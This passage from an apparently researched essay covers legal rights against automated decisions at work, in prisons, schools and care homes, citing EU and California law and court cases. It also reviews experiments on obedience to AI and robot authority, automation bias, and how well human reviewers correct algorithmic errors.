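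The strongest rights belong to people who find work through apps. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the Platform Work Directive, covers systems that "take or support" decisions. A platform therefore can't avoid most of its requirements by adding a human to the process. The directive's rules on these systems protect self-employed people as well as employees.

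Under the directive, a platform must tell people which kinds of decision its systems make, the main factors in those decisions, and how much each factor counts. A human must make any decision to suspend or end someone's account. The platform must give the worker written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. The worker can ask for a review, and the platform must reply within two weeks. If the decision violated the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or pay compensation. The platform must also give the people who oversee the system enough authority to overrule it, and may not punish them for doing so.

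These rules would have given Stephen Normandin, the Amazon Flex driver in Phoenix, most of what he lacked. A person would have had to make the decision to end his contract, and he would have received reasons for it. He could also have explained the locked apartment complexes to a contact with the authority to discuss the facts. He might still have lost the work. The directive's rights to reasons and review also exclude people who count as "business users" under an earlier EU regulation, which gives them separate protections, and this exception might matter to drivers like him. Society for Computers and Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* reports that the Council now wants to repeal parts of that regulation.

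Most workers can't use the directive yet. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law, but only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the deadline, according to *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery* (Stawiska, 2026). 444.hu's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026) adds that Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had adopted parts of it. In late November, eight states, including Germany, had not published a draft, according to Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026).

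A directive binds governments, so a courier in Berlin can't normally enforce it directly against a private company, although German courts must read existing law in line with it as far as they can. The Commission can put pressure on late governments by taking them to court, but that doesn't restore a courier's account. Human Rights Watch notes that Germany had to pay €34 million in 2025 for its delay over a directive on whistle-blowers.

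Europinione's *Quattro paesi ue hanno implementato legge per proteggere lavoratori piattaforma* (2026) cites Silvia Rainone of the European Trade Union Institute, who thinks late adoption of the directive is unsurprising in countries with recent or upcoming elections. She is more concerned that the Czech Republic might use the new law to weaken protections for workers in other sectors. The directive forbids governments from using it to justify reducing platform workers' existing protection.

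### California's law on dismissal by software

California passed its law after a broader bill failed. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 7* (2025) would have covered hiring, promotion and work assignments as well as dismissal, and protected contractors. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in October 2025. ITPro's *California bans firing by 'robo boss'* (2026) quotes his objection to "unfocused notification requirements on any business using even the most innocuous tools". Senator Jerry McNerney returned with Senate Bill 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act", which Newsom signed on 30 September 2026 and which takes effect on 1 July 2027.

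GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026) reproduces the final text, which has two main rules for discipline and dismissal:

1. An employer may not rely solely on an automated decision system.
2. An employer that relies primarily on such a system must have a human corroborate the decision. The human can use the data behind the system's output or other evidence, such as personnel files or interviews. If the output can't be corroborated, or the reviewer finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it.

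When the second rule applies, the employer must tell the worker in writing that it relied primarily on the system, that a human checked the output, and whom to contact. The worker can then request a meaningful description of the data about them that the system used. The act also forbids employers from using a system to predict that workers will exercise their legal rights and then punishing them for it.

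The act doesn't define "primarily", and National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* predicts that employers and workers will litigate its meaning. An employer has a reason to say that its manager relied on the software only somewhat, because then the employer owes the worker no notice. The act partly addresses this in cases over human review. Once someone shows that the employer used a system for the decision, the employer must prove either that it didn't rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules.

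The Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors enforce the act, which gives workers no right to sue. The civil penalty is $500 per violation. If an employer broke the rules once in each of 300 dismissals, about as many as Amazon made at its Baltimore warehouse in a year, the penalties would come to $150,000. A court could order more, including punitive damages, but a $500 penalty is unlikely to deter a large company.

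The act would have changed little for the employee whom Luna recommended dismissing in San Francisco. Andon Labs could easily have corroborated the lateness with the clock-in records. The employee might have received a formal notice and a description of the data, but the act doesn't require an employer to follow its own handbook, and the missing warning was the weakest part of the case for dismissal. The act also doesn't cover the schedule that Luna got wrong, or contractors such as Amazon Flex drivers.

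Other laws fill some of these gaps. The Contrarian notes that California's privacy regulations already require businesses to give notice before using such technology for employment decisions, and that Connecticut no longer lets employers use an automated tool as a defence to a discrimination complaint.

### Prisoners and the scores that follow them

Prisoners have less protection under European data law than workers do. The GDPR doesn't apply when public authorities use personal data to carry out criminal penalties. Instead, the Law Enforcement Directive of 2016 forbids authorities to make seriously harmful decisions by machine alone unless national law allows it and guarantees at least a right to human intervention. The rule usually doesn't cover a score that an officer reads before deciding.

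In October 2024, the Council of Europe, a human rights body with 46 member states, recommended that prison and probation services use AI only when necessary and proportionate, be able to explain its use, let people have decisions reviewed by a human, and keep AI from replacing the staff who deal with prisoners. These rules are sensible, and the last one protects human contact, which most laws on automated decisions ignore. This matters in prison because a prisoner may hardly speak to anyone except staff. But the recommendation doesn't bind governments, so a prisoner can't win a case by showing that a prison ignored it.

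Jeffrey Ewert used a much older kind of law to win his case against Canada's prison service. Ewert, a Métis man, was serving life sentences, and the service used five psychological and statistical tools to estimate how dangerous he was. The results could affect his security level and his chances of parole. He argued that researchers had developed and tested the tools mostly on non-Indigenous people, and that nobody had shown they worked for someone like him.

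In *Ewert v Canada* (2018), the Supreme Court of Canada ruled that the prison service had broken its legal duty to take all reasonable steps to keep information about prisoners accurate. The service had known about concerns with its assessment tools since 2000 but had kept using them without checking them. The court didn't find that the tools were biased, rejected Ewert's constitutional claims, and didn't order the service to stop using the tools. Even so, the ruling rightly puts the burden of checking the tools on the prison service, because it has the data to validate them and prisoners don't.

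Eric Loomis had less success in Wisconsin, where he pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The COMPAS program rated him a high risk, and he objected that he couldn't examine how it weighed his answers because its maker treated that as a trade secret. In *State v Loomis* (2016), the state's Supreme Court upheld his six-year prison sentence because he could check the answers and public records used to calculate the score, and because, it said, the judge would have passed the same sentence without the score.

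The court did limit how judges may use the score. They may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and they must receive a written warning that the method is secret, that the score describes groups instead of individuals, and that some studies suggest it may overestimate the risk posed by minority defendants. But if the score shouldn't affect the length of the sentence, it is hard to see why a judge needs it at sentencing. Experiments could partly settle whether people can discount a score once they have seen it. The right to check the inputs is also limited. Loomis could have corrected a wrong date of birth, but he couldn't have shown that the program gave his age too much weight.

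### Schools and their teachers

A year later, a federal court in Texas treated secrecy as a more serious problem. The Houston school district used software to estimate how much each teacher had improved pupils' test scores, and it used these ratings in deciding whom to dismiss. The vendor kept the method secret, so teachers couldn't reproduce their scores. The district also didn't promptly correct mistakes, partly because changing one teacher's score meant paying to rerun the analysis, which could change everybody else's.

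In May 2017, Judge Stephen Smith let the teachers take their claim of unfair procedure to trial. He accepted that the vendor could keep its secrets, but thought a public employer might then have to stop using the vendor's scores for decisions that could end someone's career. The district settled and agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores they couldn't verify. The case rested on a constitutional right to fair procedure that binds only public employers, so teachers at a private school couldn't have brought it.

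Loomis had more at stake than the Houston teachers but got less access to the reasoning. Someone facing prison surely has at least as good a claim to test the evidence as someone facing dismissal, though courts can distinguish the two cases because a judge hears other evidence before sentencing.

Pupils have had less success in court. When the government cancelled exams in England in 2020 because of the pandemic, the regulator Ofqual set A-level grades with a statistical model that lowered almost 40% of the grades teachers had proposed. The government dropped the model within days because of public anger, before any court had ruled on the pupils' rights.

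Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act of 2024 has banned AI that infers people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. A school can't, for example, use cameras to judge which pupils are bored. The Commission reads the ban as covering only inferences from biometric data, such as faces and voices, so a program that guesses a pupil's mood from her essays is probably allowed. The Platform Work Directive is stricter and forbids platforms to process any data about a worker's emotional or psychological state. California has a similar law for workplaces, Assembly Bill 1883, which takes effect in January 2027. National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* points out that the scope of the law's exception for safety tools is still uncertain.

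The AI Act also lists "high-risk" uses. In schools, these include deciding admissions, marking work and watching for cheating in exams. Developers of such systems must test them, document them and design them so that people can oversee them. Schools and employers that use them must assign competent people to oversee them and must tell the people affected. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them. Under the deal described in Mediafax's *UE simplifică normele privind IA de stimulare a inovării și interzice aplicațiile*, the rules for education and employment apply from 2 December 2027.

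Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to a clear explanation of the part a high-risk system played in a decision that seriously affected them. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, it applies even if a human made the final decision. It is in a different chapter from the postponed duties, so formally it may already apply. But it depends on the list of high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying those systems start only in 2027, so a pupil's claim under it might fail if made now.

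### Patients and residents

The AI Act's list of high-risk uses covers some decisions about care, such as whether a public authority grants someone health services and how emergency services rank patients. It doesn't obviously cover a private care home's timetable for its residents. The system at Marsh Lane may well count as high-risk when it assigns tasks to care assistants based on their past performance, but not when it decides what time Mr Dunne gets up. The ban on emotion recognition has a similar gap because it applies only at work and in education. It would stop the company from reading a care assistant's mood from her face, but not from reading the mood of the resident she is helping to dress.

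Residents have other protections. Competent patients can refuse treatment, whatever a program recommends. If an English care home wants to confine someone who can't make the decision herself, it normally needs authorisation from the local authority, which she can challenge in court. The disability convention also asks governments to respect her will and preferences. In California, Assembly Bill 1979 forbids hospitals and clinics to let AI replace a licensed professional's judgement, according to PYMNTS's *AI Can’t Fire You in California Without a Human*.

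American rules for Medicare Advantage require insurers to consider each patient's circumstances and forbid them from ending coverage because of an algorithm's forecast alone. When a plan stops paying for a nursing home, the patient can ask an independent reviewer for a quick decision. This is one of the better rights of appeal on paper, but if the allegations against UnitedHealth are right, hardly any patients used it, although those who did usually won. A 91-year-old with a broken leg, for example, may not be able to contest an insurer's decision within two days.

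### Where the rights stop

The table shows roughly where these rights stood in December 2026. "Wholly automated" refers to significant decisions with no meaningful human part.

| Right | Work | Prison | School | Care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Good for EU platform workers where the directive is law. In California, a notice after dismissal from July 2027 | Recommended, with few binding rules | In the EU, if wholly automated. More from December 2027 | In the EU, if wholly automated |
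| Reasons | Written reasons for EU platform workers who lose their accounts | Often the inputs and the score, but not the weights | In the EU, if wholly automated | In the EU, if wholly automated |
| Human review | A human must end an EU platform worker's account | In the EU, if wholly automated | In the EU, if wholly automated | In the EU, if wholly automated. US insurers must consider the individual |
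| Correction | EU platforms must put right a violation or pay | Wrong facts, but rarely a wrong method. Canada must check its tools | Wrong facts, but rarely a wrong method | Wrong facts, but rarely a wrong method |
| Outside appeal | Courts and regulators, often slow | Courts, sometimes after many years | Varies, and weak for grades | Courts for confinement, and a fast appeal for Medicare patients |
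| Refusal or exit | Workers can quit, but lose their pay | None | Little, since pupils must attend | Competent people can refuse treatment or leave, if they have somewhere to go |

Prisoners have the weakest rights overall in the table, although they need the other five rights most because they can't leave. A driver who gets no explanation from one app can sometimes sign up with another. Ewert, a prisoner, objected to the tests used on him for almost two decades before he won a declaration.

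The rights of people in care have a less visible gap, which may affect more people. Nearly all of these rights depend on a single important decision, such as a dismissal, a sentence or a refusal of coverage, but a total institution governs people mostly through small ones. A court is unlikely to hold that the time set for Mrs Pell's breakfast, bath, walk or lights-out affects her as seriously as the refusal of a loan. Together these routines make up most of her life, yet Article 22 may not cover any of them. A law could deal with this by treating a timetable for someone's whole day as one decision, with one set of reasons and one right to contest it.

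Businesses make most of the arguments that stronger rights would cost too much. A California State Assembly committee's analysis of Senate Bill 947 lists a broad coalition of industry groups, led by the California Chamber of Commerce, that opposes the bill. Human Rights Watch says employers' groups have asked the European Commission to rewrite parts of the Platform Work Directive. The Commission presents its changes to the AI Act and the GDPR as a way to simplify the rules and reduce costs.

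The argument has some force in a care home, because explaining decisions takes staff time away from residents. Suppose the system at Marsh Lane makes five decisions a day for each of its forty residents, or 73,000 a year. If a manager took five minutes to explain each one, that would take about 6,080 hours, more than three full-time jobs. If she explained only the 1% that somebody asked about, it would take 61 hours. This workload is a good reason to give most explanations on request, and Newsom had a point about notices for harmless tools. But somebody losing a job or a nursing-home bed should still get reasons and a review, since those decisions are much rarer and a mistake harms the person far more.

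Rights that people must request, such as an explanation of a decision, create little work for operators, partly because many people never ask. An operator can therefore limit this work by making its decisions easy to explain, or by making people reluctant to ask.

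## Do people defer to automated authority, and can human reviewers correct it?

A right to human review helps people only if they object to a machine's decision and the reviewer can tell whether it was wrong. Researchers have tested both conditions, but much of their evidence comes from short experiments with paid volunteers, who can leave whenever they like and will never have to deal with the machine again. That evidence applies only partly to a prison or a care home.

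### Would people accept an AI boss?

Most Americans say they would not work for an AI supervisor. In a March poll of 1,397 adults by Quinnipiac University (2026), 15% said they would take a job in which an AI program supervised them directly, assigning tasks and setting schedules (ARY News, *AI Manager Role Accepted by 15 Percent of Americans in New Poll*, 2026), and 80% said they would not (eWeek, *Most Americans Now Say AI Will Do More Harm Than Good*). Asked to suppose that an AI tool had proved more accurate than a human at reading medical scans, 81% still wanted a human and the AI to work together, and only 3% would rely on the AI alone.

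People may object less to algorithms replacing politicians. In 2021 a research centre at IE University in Spain surveyed 2,769 people in eleven countries, and 51% of the European respondents favoured giving some seats in their national parliament to an algorithm. Their answers probably reflect their views of parliament as much as their views of algorithms.

People's opinions about an imaginary job also poorly predict how they behave in a real one. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes an experiment with online workers that found no significant difference between AI and human managers in performance, motivation or perceived fairness. In five other studies, people under algorithmic managers felt that they had lower status and reported more negative emotions. People may resent an AI manager and still follow its instructions.

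### Obeying a robot

The best-known experiment on whether people defer to automated authority is *Would You Do as a Robot Commands?* (Cormier, Newman and colleagues, 2013). It adapted Stanley Milgram's studies from the 1960s, in which people gave a stranger what they believed were electric shocks because an experimenter told them to. Instead of giving shocks, participants did a boring task, renaming computer files for up to 80 minutes. Whenever they tried to stop, the experimenter urged them on with increasingly firm prompts, ending with "The experiment requires that you continue." For half the participants the experimenter was a man in a lab coat, and for the rest it was a 58-centimetre robot with a childlike voice that a hidden person controlled.

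Two of the researchers report in the World Economic Forum's *Can robots be managers, too?* (2014) that 86% of participants obeyed the man to the end and 46% obeyed the robot. The groups were small, with about 27 people in total. Some participants argued with the robot or offered it compromises, and some kept renaming files even though they suspected it was broken. The researchers had told participants they could quit whenever they liked, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Study Suggests That You Will Obey Your Future Robot Boss*, so they had no reason to think they owed the robot anything.

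It is less clear that they were obeying the robot. The researchers noted that participants may have been obeying the humans who had put it there. In a follow-up, *Please continue, we need more data*, Geiskkovitch, Seo and colleagues (2016) again found that about half of participants kept going, and that neither the robot's body nor how autonomous it seemed made a detectable difference. They suggest that its perceived status as an authority mattered more. If so, the position an operator gives a machine may affect obedience more than any feature of the machine itself.

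A second experiment from the same period, described in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016), put people in apparent danger. A robot led each participant to a meeting room, and the researchers then filled the corridor outside with artificial smoke. When the alarm went off, the robot pointed towards an exit at the back of the building instead of the marked doorway they had come in through. All 26 participants followed it, although it had just guided half of them badly. In smaller follow-up tests, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, and most people still didn't leave the way they had entered. Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* (2016) reports that most of the 42 volunteers across all the tests were students and that the US Air Force's research office paid for part of the work.

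The students may have assumed that their university wouldn't lead them into a real fire. Trusting a machine is also different from accepting its authority. The people in the smoke seem to have thought the robot knew more about the exits than they did, whereas those who renamed files obeyed without thinking the robot knew better.

### Rules and wages from AI

In *AI Versus Humans as Authority Figures*, Suri, Gächter and Kube (2026) tested whether people would follow a pointless rule. Each of 977 Americans saw twenty ten-cent coins on a screen, and one coin vanished every second. They could press a button at any time and keep whatever was left. The rule was to wait until a minus sign turned into a plus, which took twelve seconds and so cost them $1.20. Nobody enforced the rule, and breaking it harmed no one. It was followed by 64.3% of people when the instructions attributed it to ChatGPT and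 63.9% when they attributed it to another user of the same website.

This suggests that about two-thirds of people will follow a pointless rule from almost any source, at least when researchers present it to them. It doesn't show that people treat ChatGPT as an authority, because the human in the comparison was an anonymous stranger who had no authority over them either. In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025) similarly found that people followed ChatGPT's advice on a moral dilemma as readily when it gave no reasons as when it did. The same was true when the researchers attributed the advice to a moral adviser. Krügel and his colleagues think that advice gives people an easy way out of a dilemma.

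Obedience to machines has limits and varies from person to person. In four experiments with 1,701 people, *Employees adhere more to unethical instructions from human than AI supervisors* (2024) found that participants followed unethical instructions less when they came from an AI supervisor than from a human one. In *When Humans Obey AI*, a chatbot told participants to cheat in a dice game, and those who had scored higher on a questionnaire about obedience to AI cheated more.

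*Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation* (Dong, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in a workplace built inside the video game Minecraft. Each of 382 players made three attempts to craft an iron pickaxe. After each attempt, a manager rated the player as beginner, intermediate or advanced, and the player earned nothing, 20 cents or 50 cents, respectively.

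| Manager | Average pay per attempt | Effect on workers, compared with a human manager |
|---|---|---|
| A skilled human player | 29 cents | – |
| A human who saw the first program's recommendation | 26 cents | No clear difference |
| A program built on rules that people had written | 18 cents | No clear difference in fairness or motivation |
| A program trained on people's ratings of game videos | 11 cents | Felt less fairly treated and less motivated |

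The players would have earned about 28 cents if paid according to their own ratings of their skill. Those under the first program got much less but didn't feel badly treated. Dong and colleagues suggest that people don't take a low mark from a program as an insult because they see it as impersonal, and they warn of "silent exploitation". The players were mostly young men who could not talk to one another, and the experiment lasted about forty minutes. The experiment also doesn't show which manager judged the work correctly, so the program may have been accurate and the human managers too generous.

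Even so, the result counts against treating acceptance as a sign of legitimacy. Workers accepted low pay more readily when a program had set it, but that didn't give the program any more right to set it. If the residents of Marsh Lane complain less about the software than they did about Mrs Hale, who used to hold the garden key, the company shouldn't conclude that the software treats them better.

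### Pushing back

Some workers resist automated assessment by making less effort. Abel, Dawi and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithm Aversion in Prosocial Tasks*, recruited 1,491 Americans to write fundraising messages for a charity that fights hunger. Among those who cared less about the cause, people who expected an AI to assess their message spent 12–14% less time writing it, seemingly mainly because they doubted that an AI could recognise a good message. The more committed volunteers showed no detectable difference. Paying people for better messages didn't remove the effect, and neither did telling them that the AI would use human criteria.

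Others adapt to what they think the machine rewards. For *When an AI Judges Your Work*, Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026) paid 208 people to write photo captions. Those who knew ChatGPT would judge their work wrote longer captions (251 characters on average, against 229) in less time, but the captions were lower in quality relative to their length. These writers were also nearly twice as likely to paste in text from elsewhere. Employers may accept this because having ChatGPT grade everything cost $11.67 and a day's programming, while paying three graduate students to grade cost $6,480.

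Resistance can also be open and organised. "When Bots Evaluate Humans" (Nadine Ostern, Jason Thatcher and colleagues, *MIS Quarterly*, January 2026) is a case study of ClueBot, a program that removes vandalism from Wikipedia. University of Colorado Boulder's *The rise of the bot boss* (2026) summarises it as showing that workers push back when bots are given authority over them. The workers were volunteer editors, and the researchers analysed several weeks of public argument in 2010 about whether to approve the bot. At the time, it caught about 70% of vandalism but sometimes deleted honest edits.

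The editors couldn't change ClueBot themselves, so they complained to the committee that decided what bots could do, and the committee went back to the developers. The developers refined the bot's rules, limited its authority and created a formal way to challenge its decisions, and over time its error rate fell. The conditions were favourable, since the debate was public, so editors could see one another's complaints, and nobody risked losing wages by speaking up. An Amazon Flex driver who emails an appeal about his own dismissal does so in private, with his wages at stake.

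The editors' objections mattered because they showed the developers where ClueBot was making mistakes. They did not prove that the bot lacked legitimate authority to remove the edits, since vandals object too, and some honest editors were probably just attached to what they had written.

Managers can fairly complain about people who ignore a system. In *From Tool to Agent* (2026), a study of workers' experiences with AI, one manager said that ignoring its output "breaks everything for everyone else". This is Raz's point about coordination, and it would be a good reason for a resident not to jump the queue for the bath hoist. But the study also found that the output was presumed correct and that departing from it had negative consequences. Workers needed a way to challenge patterns of decisions rather than single ones. If a care assistant at Marsh Lane has worked nine of the last ten Sundays,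 the company may be able to justify each one separately and still be treating her unfairly.

### Automation bias and selective deference

Complaints like hers end up with a reviewer, who may trust the system too much. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output without looking for evidence against it, or despite that evidence. Kate Goddard and colleagues' 2012 review of medical studies found that wrong advice from decision-support software raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26%. Experience gives some protection. In a 2023 experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, very experienced radiologists classified 82% of mammograms correctly when an AI's suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%.

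Making a machine seem more human or more commanding doesn't necessarily increase its influence. Georgia Tech describes experiments in which humanlike agents swayed people less than robotic ones, possibly because people think of machines as objective. University of Toronto's *Humanoid robots that behave with less authority are more persuasive* reports that robots were less convincing when they acted like a boss. Reviewers may therefore find a plain number on a screen harder to resist than a talking robot.

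Reviewers can also show selective deference, which means they follow a machine's advice when it fits what they already believe and overrule it when it doesn't. The economist Alex Albright studied judges in Kentucky, where a risk-scoring system recommended release without money bail for many defendants. Among defendants with moderate scores, judges overrode that recommendation more often for Black people than for similar white people. A right to human review would have helped few of the Black defendants whose recommendations were overridden, because the disparity came from the judges' own decisions.

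The evidence on both tendencies is mixed. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc ran three experiments in the Netherlands, the last with civil servants. In all three, people were no more likely to follow an algorithm's advice than the same advice from a human expert. In one experiment, people were more likely to follow advice that matched ethnic stereotypes, but the civil servants were not. Dutch tax officials had recently caused a national scandal by using a discriminatory algorithm on families who claimed childcare benefits, and the researchers think this had made the civil servants more careful.

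### Ben Green's case against relying on reviewers

In a 2022 paper, *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, the legal scholar Ben Green examined 41 policies that require a person to oversee a government algorithm. Green argued that people mostly can't do what these policies expect, which is to notice when an algorithm is wrong and correct it without adding mistakes of their own. He also argued that by promising a safeguard that doesn't work, the policies make it easier for governments to use algorithms they shouldn't use at all, and allow agencies and vendors to blame front-line officials for errors.

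Green proposes that before adopting an algorithm, an agency should have to show that it suits the decision and provide evidence that the planned form of human oversight works. The public could then review the plan and reject it.

His second criticism resembles an idea of the anthropologist Madeleine Elish, who calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". In a car, the crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers. In an automated system, the person nearest the decision absorbs the blame, though she had little control over it. (Blame can move in the other direction too. Andon Labs' staff prompted and approved the dismissal that the company credited to Luna.)

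### Do reviewers catch the errors?

Experiments since Green's paper mostly support his doubts. In 2025 Kyra Wilson and colleagues at the University of Washington asked 528 people to choose job candidates with help from a simulated AI. Without the AI, or when it was unbiased, people chose equally qualified candidates of different races at equal rates. When the AI favoured one race, they chose that race's candidates up to 90% of the time. Because the candidates were equally qualified, a reviewer could have detected the bias only by looking across many choices.

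Training in how to use AI may not be enough to keep people from deferring to its errors. In a trial that Ihsan Qazi and colleagues ran in Pakistan in 2025, 44 doctors who had taken a course on AI diagnosed six written cases with suggestions from a language model. Half of the doctors saw only sound suggestions, and the other half saw suggestions with errors in three of the cases. The doctors who saw only sound suggestions scored about 85% for accuracy, and those who saw errors scored about 73%.

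AI Productivity's *UPenn Study* reports similar results from Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave, who gave 359 people reasoning and knowledge questions and the option of asking ChatGPT. Those who asked followed it 92.7% of the time when it was right and 79.8% when it was wrong. The difference of about 13 points is a rough measure of how much they checked its answers. The participants had little at stake, so a manager deciding on somebody's job might check more carefully. But in IBTimes UK's *'ChatGPT Told Him Who To Hire And Fire'*, a lawyer says her former boss based hiring and firing decisions solely on his conversations with ChatGPT. Her account alone is weak evidence of how common such managers are.

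Most respondents to the Quinnipiac poll assumed that a human and a machine together would be better than a more accurate machine alone. Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues tested that assumption in 2024 by combining the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. Working together tended to help when the people alone were better than the AI, probably because they could tell when to ignore it.

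### When review helps

Reviewers do better when they have information that the machine lacks. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who take calls about possible child abuse see a risk score for each family. A technical fault once made the software show wrong scores, and Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues later compared these with the correct ones. The staff had been less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, although nobody had told them about the fault. They had heard the caller and could look up the family's records. The human managers in the Minecraft experiment had also watched the work themselves, and the program's recommendation moved their average payment only about a quarter of the way towards the amount it recommended.

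Reviewers can also be asked to decide before they see the machine's answer. This makes them more independent, which helps only if their own judgement is good. Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues tried this with 19 veterinary radiologists in 2022. Those who first recorded their own opinion agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong.

Time pressure may affect reviewers less than one would expect, though they still need enough time to read the case. Emely Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathologists to estimate the proportion of tumour cells in tissue samples. In 7% of cases, the pathologists abandoned a correct estimate because of wrong advice from an AI. Time pressure didn't make this more frequent, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

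Reviewers also need the power to reverse a decision and no reason to fear using it. Wikipedia's committee had both. UnitedHealth's case managers reportedly risked discipline if they strayed too far from the predicted length of stay, and training would not have removed that risk. The pressure can also be subtler. In later work on Kentucky, Albright found that a recommendation to release someone made judges more lenient in borderline cases, apparently because they would be blamed less if the defendant went on to commit a crime. A judge who goes against the recommendation, whether to detain or to release, has to answer for the result alone.

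### What a reviewer would do at Marsh Lane

Suppose the system at Marsh Lane makes 200 decisions a day and gets ten of them wrong. The manager is a good reviewer who corrects eight in ten of the wrong decisions she checks, but she also wrongly overturns one in ten of the right ones. If she checks everything, she corrects eight mistakes a day and introduces 19 new ones. If she checks only the ten decisions a day that residents complain about, and five of those are wrong, she corrects four mistakes a day and introduces one new one every two days.

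| What the manager checks | Wrong decisions left each day |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 |
| All 200 decisions | 21 |
| The 10 that residents complain about | About 6.5 |

The manager is more useful when residents complain, because she then knows where to look. An operator that discourages complaints loses its best source of information about errors. But complaints can't be the only source, since some residents never complain, and the people in the Minecraft experiment felt fairly treated even on much lower pay. The manager should also review some decisions that nobody has questioned and look for patterns over several months.

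A reviewer who makes the system slightly less accurate might still be worth having if Mr Dunne can put his case to her and she can change the decision. Under the software, he had no one who could answer for it. A manager who approves forty timetables on her phone without reading them doesn't fix that, because he can learn her name and complain to her, and the door will still open at eight.

The company can test which kind of reviewer it has. Airports test their baggage screeners by inserting images of fake weapons into X-ray scans. Similarly, the company could add a few plainly bad timetables to those the manager approves each evening, such as one that sends Mr Dunne to bed at five in the afternoon, and withdraw them before they took effect. If she approved them all, the company should not tell Mr Dunne that a person had considered his case.
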